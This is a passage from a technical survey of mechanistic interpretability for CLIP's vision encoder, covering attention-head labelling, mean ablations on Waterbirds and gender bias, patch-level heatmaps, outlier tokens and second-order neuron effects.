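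Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the first three heads "letters", "geo-locations" and "counting", but the fourth has no obvious theme. They suggest that a head like this may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* adds that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several.

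Even a neat list of descriptions can mislead. The algorithm always returns the best description in the pool, however poor the fit. Variance also ignores sign, so a head's output may point away from a description as often as toward it. And from the second description on, the algorithm uses only the part of the text embedding that remains after step 4. For example, if the first direction is (1, 0) and the embedding of "an oval" is (4, 3), the algorithm keeps (0, 3) under the label "an oval", although its cosine with the original embedding is only 0.6.

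TextSpan also leaves people to name each head's theme by reading its list of descriptions. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) proposes a score for how well those descriptions fit the label. To check how much of a head the top descriptions cover, Basile and colleagues picked five descriptions for each late head using only its first principal component, then compared them with TextSpan's five. The two sets were extremely similar for the letter head, L22.H8, but differed substantially for other heads, which suggests that those heads' roles are spread over several components.

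### Keeping 60 directions per head

The test of the late layers alone also used 60 TextSpan directions per head, and ViT-L/14 reached 72.77% accuracy, against 75.25% for the intact embedding. Each head has only 64 dimensions, and TextSpan projects the descriptions into the head's own space before choosing among them, so 60 directions fill nearly all of it. Gandelsman and colleagues nevertheless describe this as approximating a 768-dimensional vector in a 60-dimensional space that text can explain. Even a 60-dimensional subspace chosen at random would keep 60/64 of the variance on average, or about 94%, and TextSpan picks directions with high variance. The accuracy would therefore be high even if the descriptions had little to do with what the head responds to. The result is good evidence that the late heads are sufficient for this task when all other terms are replaced by their averages,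 but weak evidence that the descriptions capture what each head responds to.

Comparing pools of descriptions is more informative about the text. Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the test with 10 to 60 directions per head, chosen from the ChatGPT descriptions or from an equally large pool of common English words or random vectors. The ChatGPT descriptions gave the highest accuracy of the three at every number of directions. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for ImageNet's classes did better still when few directions were allowed, but with 60 it was only about as accurate as the general ChatGPT pool. This is expected from the rank limit, because the choice of directions matters less as they fill the head's space. Descriptions could also be expected to beat random vectors without being accurate labels, because CLIP's training aligned images with text.

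### Averaging out the location heads

Interventions test the labels more directly. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads that seemed to encode geography or the setting of the image, and averaged out those heads on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L/14, but only from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H/14.

The worst combination isn't the same in the two encoders, so the results for all four are more informative:

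| Bird and background | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after | ViT-H/14 before | ViT-H/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Water bird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds measures how much the background affects CLIP's answers. For water birds, the gap shrank from 26.9 to 14.3 points in ViT-L/14 and from 32.6 to 19.0 in ViT-H/14. For land birds, it shrank from 47.1 to 22.0 in ViT-L/14 and from 25.4 to 10.1 in ViT-H/14. The ablation removed about half of the background's influence in both encoders. ViT-H/14 also tends to answer "landbird" whatever the background, and the ablation made this worse. This tendency is the main reason its worst-group accuracy stayed low.

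The control with ten random heads reached 57.7% in ViT-L/14 but only 37.0% in ViT-H/14, slightly below the intact encoder. Reporting the best of five attempts favours the random heads, which makes the comparison more demanding. It would be stronger still if the random heads came from the same layers as the location heads, because removing a random head from an early layer has little direct effect. The description of the control doesn't mention matching the heads by layer.

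Yeo and colleagues found no difference between replacing the contributions of their background heads with averages and replacing them with zeros. This suggests that the heads' average contribution doesn't favour either class much, as in the duck example.

### Heads linked to gender

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) matched their random heads by layer. They had ViT-L/14 name the profession shown in each of 25,416 photos of people from 42 professions. The intact model was right 64.30% of the time, with large differences between men and women. It recognised 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and called 78.2% of the female doctors nurses.

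To find heads involved in this, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's contribution over all photos of a profession. They compared the average with text embeddings for the profession and for demographic groups, such as "woman" or "elderly". A head became a candidate if it matched one demographic group clearly better than the others and was also somewhat related to the profession. This left four heads: two in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23. The researchers mean-ablated these four and compared the result with that of ten random sets with the same number of heads from each layer.

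| | Accuracy | Gender bias (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads averaged | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads averaged | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

Cramér's V measures how much the predictions for people in the same profession depend on gender, from 0 (not at all) to 1. The fall of 0.019 is small overall, but it is concentrated in a few professions and comes mostly from one head. Averaging out L23.H4 alone raised the share of female doctors recognised as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%, while the share for men rose only from 37.2% to 38.3%. Among doctors, that head accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias.

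Averaging out all four heads shifted some of the errors elsewhere. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because CLIP now mistook more of them for doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the ablation as a way to locate bias, not to remove it. For age, averaging out three selected heads only reduced the bias from 0.224 to 0.222, and CLIP still recognised only 44.8% of older guards, compared with about 90% of young ones. Age may be spread over more heads, or the comparison with text may be worse at finding the relevant ones.

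The random control doesn't fully address a weakness in the selection. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds for what counts as a clear match, and kept the pair that gave the lowest bias without a loss of accuracy. They searched on the same photos they used for the evaluation, while the random sets had no such search. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the fall in bias is more than nine times the standard deviation among the random sets. L23.H4 evidently influences these predictions, but it is less clear whether its match with the text would have singled it out without the search. A test on new photos would help settle that.

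### Suppressing heads while the encoder runs

All these ablations changed the finished sum, whereas Lin and colleagues suppressed heads during the forward pass. Their results, such as the rise in average recall from 79.9% to 81.1% after suppressing the head whose removal helped most, therefore include indirect effects as well as direct ones. Suppressing a head changes every token's attention weights, so later layers can respond to altered patch tokens as well as to an altered class token. These indirect effects can be substantial. Suppressing head 11 in layer 3, the fourth of 12 layers, lowered recall to 77.2%, a bigger change than the best gain, even though heads that early had almost no direct effect in the ablations of other CLIP encoders.

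The best head is in layer 11, the last one, so no later attention layer can use the altered patch tokens, and the head affects the output only through the class token. The 1.2-point gain can come only from the head's direct effect, the resulting change in the last MLP layer's output, and the recomputed final normalization.

The suppression, which multiplies the patches' weights by 0.1 and then rescales, is also uneven. If a token gives half of its attention to the class token, the rule cuts the patches' share from 50% to 9%. If it gives the class token 10%, the patches' share falls from 90% to 47%. At 1%, the share only falls from 99% to 91%, because rescaling restores nearly everything the factor of 0.1 removed. A head that gives little attention to the class token therefore stays largely intact, so a small change in recall doesn't prove that the head is unimportant.

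Picking the best of 144 heads on 1,000 validation images also exaggerates the gain somewhat. Lin and colleagues suppressed all the heads that had each improved recall when suppressed alone. This raised recall from 79.9% to 82.5% on the images used to choose the heads and from 81.1% to 82.6% on separate test images. The gain shrank from 2.6 to 1.5 points on the test images but didn't disappear, so some heads do hurt this kind of search.

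### Decomposing the weights without images

TextSpan describes what a head wrote for a particular set of images. If the set contains no snow, a head that encodes seasons may get the wrong label. Gentile and colleagues avoid this with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), a method from March 2026 that analyses the value-output matrix itself. They split the matrix by singular value decomposition into 64 pairs of directions. Each pair has a direction $u_j$ that the head reads, a direction $v_j$ that it writes, and a strength $\sigma_j$. With $x_i$ for the normalized vector of token $i$, and again without biases, the head adds the following to the class token:

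$$\sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\langle u_j,x_i\rangle\Big)v_j$$

The number in the large brackets depends on the image, and everything else comes from the weights. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs.

Gentile and colleagues label a written direction by expressing it as a combination of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database of over a million concepts. Their algorithm favours phrases that fit both the direction and each other. The labels for the strongest direction of L23.H8 include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for the strongest direction of L22.H7 include "late december" and "winterwear". The strongest directions of L23.H4, the head that dominated the gender results, concern men, women, children and couples. This agrees with Yasser and colleagues' finding, although both methods rely on CLIP's own text encoder and could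 share its errors.

Working with single directions allows finer edits than removing a head. Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each of the 4,096 labels relates to backgrounds, and set the strength of the related ones to zero. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, they got these results:

| | Overall accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
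| Location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing single directions beats zeroing whole heads by 2.6 points on the worst combination, but it doesn't beat the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues got in 2023 by replacing whole heads with their averages. Its advantage may therefore depend on how the heads are ablated. Because the edit changes the weights, it can also act through later layers, so it doesn't test direct effects alone.

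Because SITH ignores the attention weights, it can't measure how much a head uses a direction. Gentile and colleagues note that the real contribution also depends on the attention weights and on how well the tokens match $u_j$. Suppose one direction has a strength of 10, but the number in brackets varies by only 0.1 between photos. Another has a strength of 2, and its number varies by 3. The first changes the head's output by 1 and the second by 6, though ranking by strength alone would put the first one higher. The number can also be negative, in which case the head writes the opposite of what the label describes.

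SITH decomposes the matrix without using images, but its labelling step subtracts an average image embedding, computed over a large collection of captioned photos, to correct for the offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Because SITH leaves out the query and key matrices, which produce the attention weights, it can show that a head can write "red" but not which parts of a photo would make it do so.

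## Splitting the embedding over image patches

A head's contribution adds up terms from all 257 token positions, so it doesn't show how much each part of the image contributed. Grouping the attention terms by position instead gives one vector per position, $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$. In ViT-L/14, each of these vectors is the sum of 24 × 16 = 384 terms, one for each head in each layer. Position 0 is the class token, and positions 1 to 256 are the image patches.

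### From patch vectors to heatmaps

The inner product $\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},t\rangle$ is the number of points that position $i$ adds to the score of a text $t$. Arranging the 256 patch values in their 16 × 16 grid gives a heatmap for that text. In the two-patch example, the face added 3 points to the score for "dog" and the lawn added 5, so the lawn would be the hotter patch. A negative value means that the patch lowers the score.

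One head's terms give a heatmap in the same way, with $\langle c_{i,l,h},t\rangle$ as the value of patch $i$. Adding up the maps of all 384 heads gives the full map. Gandelsman and colleagues combined these maps with their TextSpan labels. For one photo, the description that best matched the output of head L22.H13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributing patches were those showing the Eiffel Tower. Single examples like this support a head's label but don't show how often the map and the label agree.

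Subtracting the second text's heatmap from the first text's heatmap shows which areas make the image more similar to the first text than to the second. As with heads, only the difference matters for classification. A patch that adds 5 points to both "dog" and "cat" is hot on both maps but doesn't affect the choice between them.

### Terms that belong to no patch

The patch vectors don't add up to the image embedding. The complete sum is

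$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}c_{\text{token}}^{i}+c_{\text{token}}^{0}+P'z+\sum_{l}P'm^{l}$$

Only the first sum belongs to image patches. The other terms come from the class token's attention to itself, the MLP layers and the initial token. Gandelsman and colleagues write the embedding as the sum of the position vectors alone, which is correct only if one ignores the MLP and initial-token terms or treats them as constants. Suppose a text has a score of 20, with 13 from the patches, 2 from the class token, 4 from the MLP layers and 1 from the initial token. The heatmap values then add up to 13, and the decomposition does not assign the other 7 points to any place in the image.

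The class token's own term isn't empty. By the late layers, the class token has already collected information from the patches, and when a head attends to the class token, it writes some of this information into the stream again. The information comes from the image but no longer has a location. To find out how much it matters, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced this term with its average over ImageNet's validation set, first alone and then together with the MLP terms:

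| Terms averaged | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.22% | 75.25% | 77.95% |
| Class token's own term | 69.37% | 74.38% | 76.89% |
| Class token's own term and all MLP terms | 67.32% | 73.87% | 76.29% |

Replacing the class token's own term with its average over images lowers ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point in each encoder. If the MLP terms have already been replaced with their averages, the drop is only 0.25 points in ViT-L/14 and 0.01 in ViT-H/14. Nearly all the differences between images that CLIP needs for this task therefore enter the final sum through the patch terms. This justifies leaving the other terms out of a heatmap for an ImageNet class. The evidence is weaker for heatmaps of other texts, such as a place or a mood, because the ablation only measured how well CLIP identifies the main object.

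Peng and colleagues close this gap by adding an equal share of the averaged MLP and initial-token terms to each patch vector, which doesn't change which patch scores highest for a given text. They use the resulting vectors to separate an object from its background. For each patch, they convert the match with every class name into a probability, then subtract the highest of these probabilities from one to get the probability that the patch is background. They then average the patch vectors, weighted by their background probabilities, to get an embedding of the background alone. They subtract a multiple of this embedding's class scores from those of the whole image, and they also combine the object's embedding with other backgrounds.

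On Waterbirds, one version of this method raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 52.5% to 85.7%. The patch vectors must contain some usable information about location for this to work, but the gain comes from the whole procedure, not just the split into patches.

### Locating objects in ImageNet photos

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the heatmaps on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photos in which people have outlined the object. For each photo, they computed the heatmap for the name of the correct class and applied a threshold to label each pixel as object or background.

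Three measures compare the result with the outline. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly classified as object or background. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the prediction and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together, and mIoU is the mean of this ratio for object and background. Suppose an object covers 30 of 100 pixels and the heatmap marks 40, of which 25 are on the object. Pixel accuracy is 80%. The IoU is 25/45 = 0.56 for the object and 55/75 = 0.73 for the background, so the mIoU is 0.64. The third measure, mean average precision (mAP), is based on the ranking of the pixels and needs no threshold.

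| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer et al. | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

GradCAM and the 2021 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf use gradients to explain a prediction. The patch contributions score higher than both methods on all three measures, and lead the better of the two by 7 points in mIoU. They also beat the raw attention weights by more than 10 points, so it helps to consider the heads' outputs as well as their attention weights.

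The test is fairly easy because the method receives the name of the correct class and only has to separate one object from everything else.

Before applying the threshold, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted an average heatmap, computed over the descriptions of all ImageNet classes. Because the inner product is linear, this is the same as subtracting the average text embedding $\bar t$ from the text:

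$$\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},t\rangle-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},t_k\rangle=\langle c_{\text{token}}^{i},\,t-\bar t\,\rangle$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The subtraction removes whatever a patch adds to every class alike. In this invented example, the wall is the hottest patch for "dog" until one takes into account that it is just as hot for the average class:

| Patch | Score for "dog" | Average over all classes | Difference |
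|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Lawn | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall | 6 | 6 | 0 |

After the subtraction, a positive value means the patch contributes more to the score for this class than to the score for the average class, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

Balasubramanian and colleagues got similar results with image encoders that have no paired text encoder, after training linear maps to take each component's contributions into CLIP's space. The decomposition scored an mIoU of 52.9 for DeiT and 48.6 for DINO, while the method of Chefer and colleagues scored 47.9 and 45.4. For Swin and MaxViT, they could compare only with GradCAM, which scored 23.6 and 17.0, while the decomposition scored 43.4 and 42.4. The agreement between heatmaps and outlines therefore doesn't depend on training the image encoder with captions.

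### Comparing contributions with final patch states

A more obvious way to get a vector for each patch would be to apply the final normalization and projection to its token after the last block, as CLIP does with the class token. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares these final patch states with the patches' contributions for the validation photos of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which people have drawn a box around each object. Each contribution vector in the paper covers one attention layer, summed over its heads, and the formula leaves out the final normalization.

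In the first test, they averaged the vectors of all patches in an object's box and checked whether the correct category name was the closest text (region accuracy). In the second, they checked whether the patch that best matched the category name was inside the box (pointing accuracy). The results, in percent, were:

| Vector for each patch | Region, ViT-B/16 | Region, ViT-L/14 | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, ViT-L/14 |
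|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch state | 11.3 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 14.0 |
| Last layer's values, without attention weights | 8.4 | 7.4 | 21.8 | 26.4 |
| Contribution, fourth layer from the end | 7.9 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 60.8 |
| Contribution, third from the end | 25.5 | 32.9 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Contribution, second from the end | 37.0 | 42.8 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Contribution, last layer | 43.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 | 68.9 |

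In ViT-L/14, the last layer's contributions identify 47.1% of the regions, while the final patch states identify only 8.7%. The final states match an object's name slightly better outside its box than inside it, by 0.048 on average, whereas the last layer's contributions match it better inside the box, by 0.287.

The weak result of the final states is less surprising given CLIP's design. The encoder discards the patch tokens after the last block, so training never compared them with text. It compared captions with the image embedding, which includes each patch's contribution.

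Liu and colleagues also examined the last block step by step, to find out where the patch tokens stop matching the text. For ViT-L/14, they compared the vectors at the patch positions at each stage:

| Vector at the patch position | Region accuracy | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the last block | 0.9% | 12.2% |
| Output of the attention layer | 37.9% | 55.5% |
| Input plus attention output | 9.9% | 13.8% |
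| Output of the MLP layer | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Final patch state | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| Final state, MLP output averaged over patches | 8.7% | 13.6% |

The attention layer's output vectors match the text well, but most of the match disappears when the encoder adds them to the residual stream. The MLP layer doesn't cause this loss, which occurs before the MLP output is added and remains when every patch gets the same average MLP output. In ViT-B/16, region accuracy also falls at the addition, from 35.7% to 15.1%.

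Adding the attention output to the patch token makes the local information harder to detect without destroying it. Suppose the attention output is (0, 3), the text embedding is (0, 1), and the patch token is (10, 0). The attention output has a cosine similarity of 1 with the text embedding, while the sum, (10, 3), has a similarity of only 0.29. Subtracting (10, 0) from the sum recovers the attention output. Liu and colleagues describe the information as less directly accessible after the addition.

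The attention output probably matches text because training shaped the last layer's value-output matrices only through their effect on the class token. The heads use the same matrices at the patch positions, but their output there doesn't affect the embedding because no later layer uses the patch tokens.

How much the attention weights help is less clear and seems to depend on the test. Within one head, the weight only makes a patch's vector longer or shorter, which doesn't change its cosine with a text. But each head has its own weight for the patch, so the weights can change the direction of the sum over heads. Liu and colleagues conclude from the large gap between the unweighted values and the contributions that the class token's attention selects the evidence that fits the text. Their segmentation results don't fully support this. When they labelled every patch with its best-matching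 class, the unweighted values of ViT-B/16 reached an average mIoU of 26.3 on five datasets, slightly more than the 25.6 of the last layer's contributions.

These scores are also much lower than the 54.50 on ImageNet-segmentation, because here the method has to assign each patch one of many classes. The final patch states scored only 11.9.

TraceCLIP, the segmentation method that Liu and colleagues built from this finding, uses the contributions only as a guide. It first gives each patch a provisional label and a confidence. It then measures paths between patches. Each step to a neighbouring patch adds 1 to the path's length if the two patches have the same label, and 1 plus the lower of their confidences if they don't. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, a step across a boundary adds 1.6. Finally, the method averages the last layer's values over patches that look alike and are connected by a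 short path. This reached an average mIoU of 39.8 with ViT-B/16, compared with 37.5 for the same averaging without path lengths and 38.2 for the best earlier method that needed no training. The contributions help find boundaries, but most of the segmentation quality comes from averaging over similar patches.

### Where the evidence comes from

A large contribution from a patch means that the attention layers read information at that token position. That information may have come from elsewhere in the image, because by the late layers, which supply most of the direct effects, each patch token has taken in information from other patches many times.

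An example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose the face patch starts as (4, 0), the lawn patch as (0, 2), and the text embedding for "dog" is (1, 0). An early layer adds half of the face's vector to the lawn's, which becomes (2, 2). A late head then copies the patches to the class token with attention weights of 0.25 for the face and 0.75 for the lawn.

| | Vector when the late head reads it | Contribution | Points for "dog" |
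|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Lawn | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |

The lawn contributes 60% of the score, although all the evidence came from the face. If we keep the attention weights the same and erase the lawn from the photo, so that its patch starts as (0, 0), the score remains 2.5. If we erase the face instead, the score falls to 0.

*SAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical image classification, describes the same problem for classifiers that add up scores from the last layer's patch tokens. The prediction is an exact sum over patches, but the location of an influential token still doesn't identify the image region responsible for it.

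Each patch token keeps some connection to its position in the image, because the residual stream carries the patch's starting vector forward and the layers only add to it. Results on ImageNet-segmentation and COCO show that this connection is often strong enough for the heatmaps to locate an object. The heatmaps couldn't follow outlines if the tokens had mixed completely.

But a heatmap can match an object's outline without showing what CLIP relied on. The Waterbirds experiments showed that CLIP often uses the background. If it recognises a duck partly by the water, an accurate heatmap would include the water, and the segmentation test would count those pixels as errors. Covering parts of the photo and running the encoder again would test directly which parts CLIP relied on. The ImageNet-segmentation and COCO tests didn't include this step.

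### Patches that the encoder uses as storage

Some patch tokens lose most of their connection to their location in the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens in large vision transformers are roughly ten times as long as the rest. They studied these outliers mainly in DINOv2, a model trained without text, where about 2% of the tokens were affected. The outliers appear in patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background. They suggest that the network detects patches with little information of their own and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

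Their tests support this. A linear classifier correctly identified a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Outliers were much better for identifying what the whole image showed. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given a single token was right 79.1% of the time when the token was an outlier and 17.1% of the time when it was normal.

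OpenCLIP's encoders also have outlier tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tests on one of the smaller encoders. A single outlier token was enough to classify 69.5% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 59.2% for a normal token and 75.8% for the class token. Reconstructing a patch's pixels from its token gave a larger error for outliers (984) than for normal tokens (573).

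The evidence that outlier tokens lose position information was mixed. A linear classifier's guesses of position were farther off on average for outliers than for normal tokens, but they were exactly right slightly more often (8.2% versus 6.8%). Even normal tokens in this encoder hold little position information that a linear classifier can use, so the loss of pixel information is the clearer result for CLIP.

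Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the outliers in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to the MLP layer of block 6 (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025). Immediately after that layer, the class token starts to attend heavily to these patches. The outliers therefore appear before the late attention layers write most of the embedding.

Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP layer seem to drive the effect, and Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers to any patch they chose by changing these neurons' activations. They used this on photos with a misleading word written over an object, which often makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing lowered the success rate of these attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, and painting over the writing lowered it to 7.6%. Turning a patch into an outlier therefore removes its local content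 about as effectively as deleting it from the photo. A high value for such a patch on a heatmap is hardly evidence about what the patch shows.

Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers from the image patches into an extra token added to the input. They then used the class token's attention weights in OpenCLIP's last layer as a heatmap on ImageNet-segmentation. Moving the outliers raised mIoU from 34.7 to 40.0 and mAP from 79.2 to 82.1, but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0 to 74.2. Although the heatmaps changed, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.4% for ViT-L/14 and 71.3% for ViT-B/16.

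The outliers are useful to CLIP, however. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible for them instead of moving the neurons' activity to the extra token, the zero-shot accuracy of ViT-B/16 dropped by about 20%.

Cleaner maps don't always make objects easier to find. With an algorithm that discovers objects without labels, moving the outliers raised OpenCLIP's score on one dataset only from 30.8 to 30.9. Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training OpenCLIP with extra tokens from the start, but its score on the same dataset fell from 38.8 to 37.1. Each change raised DINOv2's score by about 20 points.

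These studies measured attention weights and token lengths, not the patch contributions in CLIP's sum, so the size of the distortion in those heatmaps is unknown. We can still predict the kind of distortion from the formula. An outlier's large attention weight carries over to its contribution, but its length doesn't, because each attention layer normalizes the tokens before processing them. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found tokens in a DINOv2 model that receive very high attention without being unusually long. Finding the patches that distort a heatmap therefore calls for checking attention weights as well as lengths.

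Subtracting the average heatmap can correct only part of the problem. If an outlier adds 6 points to every class, the subtraction removes all 6, as with the wall in the earlier example. But an outlier that stores information about the whole image can favour the correct class. In a photo of a dog, a piece of blank wall might add 9 points to "dog" and 6 to the average class. The 3 points left after subtraction would make the wall look like part of the dog.

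Moving the outliers into an extra token and recomputing the contributions would show how much of the original heatmap was misplaced. Any contribution from the extra token would be information that the heatmap had assigned to background patches.

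## Neurons whose influence the sum does not show

The decomposition counts everything a late attention head copies to the class token, including what earlier layers computed, as that head's contribution. An earlier layer can therefore look almost irrelevant even though later heads depend on it.

In their 2024 paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues studied such a layer, the MLP layer of block 9 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. This encoder has 12 blocks, numbered from 0, so only two attention layers and two MLP layers come after the layer they studied. The encoder cuts an image into 49 patches, which together with the class token give 50 token positions. At every position, each of the layer's 3,072 neurons computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream.

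### Three measurements

A neuron's direct effect depends only on its activation at the class token. If that activation is $p_0$ and the neuron's fixed vector is $w$, the direct effect is $p_0Pw$, ignoring normalization.

The second-order effect follows the neuron's vector from every token position through one later attention layer to the output:

$$\phi(I)=\sum_{l'=10}^{11}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w$$

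Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, and the attention weights $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ keep their measured values, as in the direct sum. The rest, $PW_{VO}^{l',h}w$, is a fixed vector for each head.

The third measurement replaces the neuron's activation at each position with its average for that position and reruns the rest of the encoder. Gandelsman and colleagues call the resulting change the indirect effect, but it also includes the direct route, so it corresponds to what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect.

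In an invented example, a neuron's activation at the class token is 1 in every photo, which adds 2 points to the score for "dog". On the patch with the animal's face, its activation is 3 for dogs and 0 for cats. A head in layer 10 gives that patch a weight of 0.5, and the head's matrix turns the neuron's vector into one worth 4 points for "dog". The second-order effect is 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6 points for dogs and 0 for cats.

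If half of the photos show dogs, averaging the direct effect changes nothing, while averaging the second-order effect gives every photo 3 points and removes the difference between the dog photos and the rest. Rerunning the encoder with the average activation of 1.5 on the face also gives 3 points through this head, but the later layers receive a different input. If one of them adds 2 points to "dog" in the dog photos as a result, part of the difference returns.

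### Results for layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues applied the last two measurements to all neurons in layer 9 at once. They computed the averages on about 5,000 ImageNet training images and the accuracy on the validation set.

| Effect averaged | Routes covered | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Information copied by attention layer 10 or 11 | 29.6% |
| Indirect | All routes, with later layers recomputed | 52.3% |

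For comparison, Peng and colleagues measured 65.63% for an intact ViT-B/32. Their set-up may differ in its details, so the losses of 36 points for the second-order effects and 13 for the indirect ones are only approximate. When they averaged the direct effects of all 12 MLP layers together, their score fell by about one point.

In ViT-B/32, averaging the second-order effects reduced performance most in layers 8 to 10. The attention layers with the largest direct effects are 9 to 11, so the important neurons are just before the heads that contribute most of the embedding. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

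The direct sum already includes the second-order effects, inside the terms of the later attention heads. A head's term depends on the vectors at the token positions, and each of those vectors is a sum of what earlier layers added. A neuron's second-order effect is the part of the later heads' terms that comes from what that neuron added, so including it in the direct sum as a new term would count it twice.

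### Why the two ablations disagree

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the 23-point gap between the two accuracies to self-repair. They also argue that many neurons encode the same concept, so others can compensate when one is missing.

The formula suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because the two ablations remove different information. The second-order effect is a product of activations and attention weights, so averaging it removes the variation in both. When the activations are replaced with their averages and the model is rerun, the attention weights can still vary between images.

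Suppose a neuron's activation on the face patch is 2 in every photo, but the head gives that patch a weight of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for cats. At 4 points per unit, the second-order effect is 7.2 points for dogs and 0.8 for cats. Averaging the effect gives both 4 points and removes the difference. Replacing the activation with its average of 2 changes nothing, so rerunning the model gives the same result as the intact model, even though no layer has compensated. One could measure how much this matters by averaging only the activations in the formula and keeping each image's own attention weights.

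A second comparison has a similar problem. The main direction of a neuron's second-order effect explains 48.2% of its variance, compared with 11.0% for the indirect effect. Gandelsman and colleagues take this as an advantage because a single direction is easier to describe with text. But the formula limits the second-order effect of a neuron in layer 9 to combinations of 24 fixed vectors, one for each head in the last two attention layers (apart from normalization constants). The indirect effect has no such limit. Still, 48.2% is far more than the 4% that one direction would explain if the variance were spread evenly over 24.

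A test on the intact encoder gives better evidence that second-order effects describe real behaviour. Gandelsman and colleagues matched each neuron's main direction with words and looked for words linked to a wrong class through the same neurons. They then used an image generator to make pictures containing the things those words describe. On average, CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs. The average was 6.3 when the words came from the neurons' indirect effects, and 0.3 with random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP chose the wrong class for 5 to 8 out of 100 pictures made with the second-order method, and for 0 to 3 made with the indirect one.

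### Routes through several later layers

The direct sum leaves out every route that passes through a later layer, and the second-order effect recovers only the routes that pass through one attention layer and no other layer. A route from layer 9 can pass through or skip each of the four layers after it, which gives 2⁴ = 16 routes. The direct sum covers one of these, and the second-order effect covers two. The other 13, which neither covers, pass through at least one MLP layer or through both attention layers.

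For an early layer, the second-order effect covers a much smaller share of the routes to the output. The MLP layer of block 0 has 22 layers after it, so it has more than four million routes, and only 11 of them pass through one attention layer and no other layer. Neurons in early layers could matter a lot through longer routes. The finding that layers 8 to 10 matter most therefore applies only to second-order effects.

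Longer routes are also harder to separate. An attention layer with fixed attention weights processes each part of its input independently, apart from normalization, but an MLP layer responds to the whole vector at once. Its response to one neuron therefore isn't a separate term in a sum unless its non-linear part is also frozen.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to trace longer routes in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It treats the encoder as a graph whose edges carry what one head or MLP layer adds to the input of another. To test an edge, the researchers replace the vector it carries with the one from a copy of the photo in which a program has painted over the object. If this barely changes the score of the correct class, they delete the edge and test the next. The remaining edges form a circuit,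 a small part of the network that still recognizes the class.

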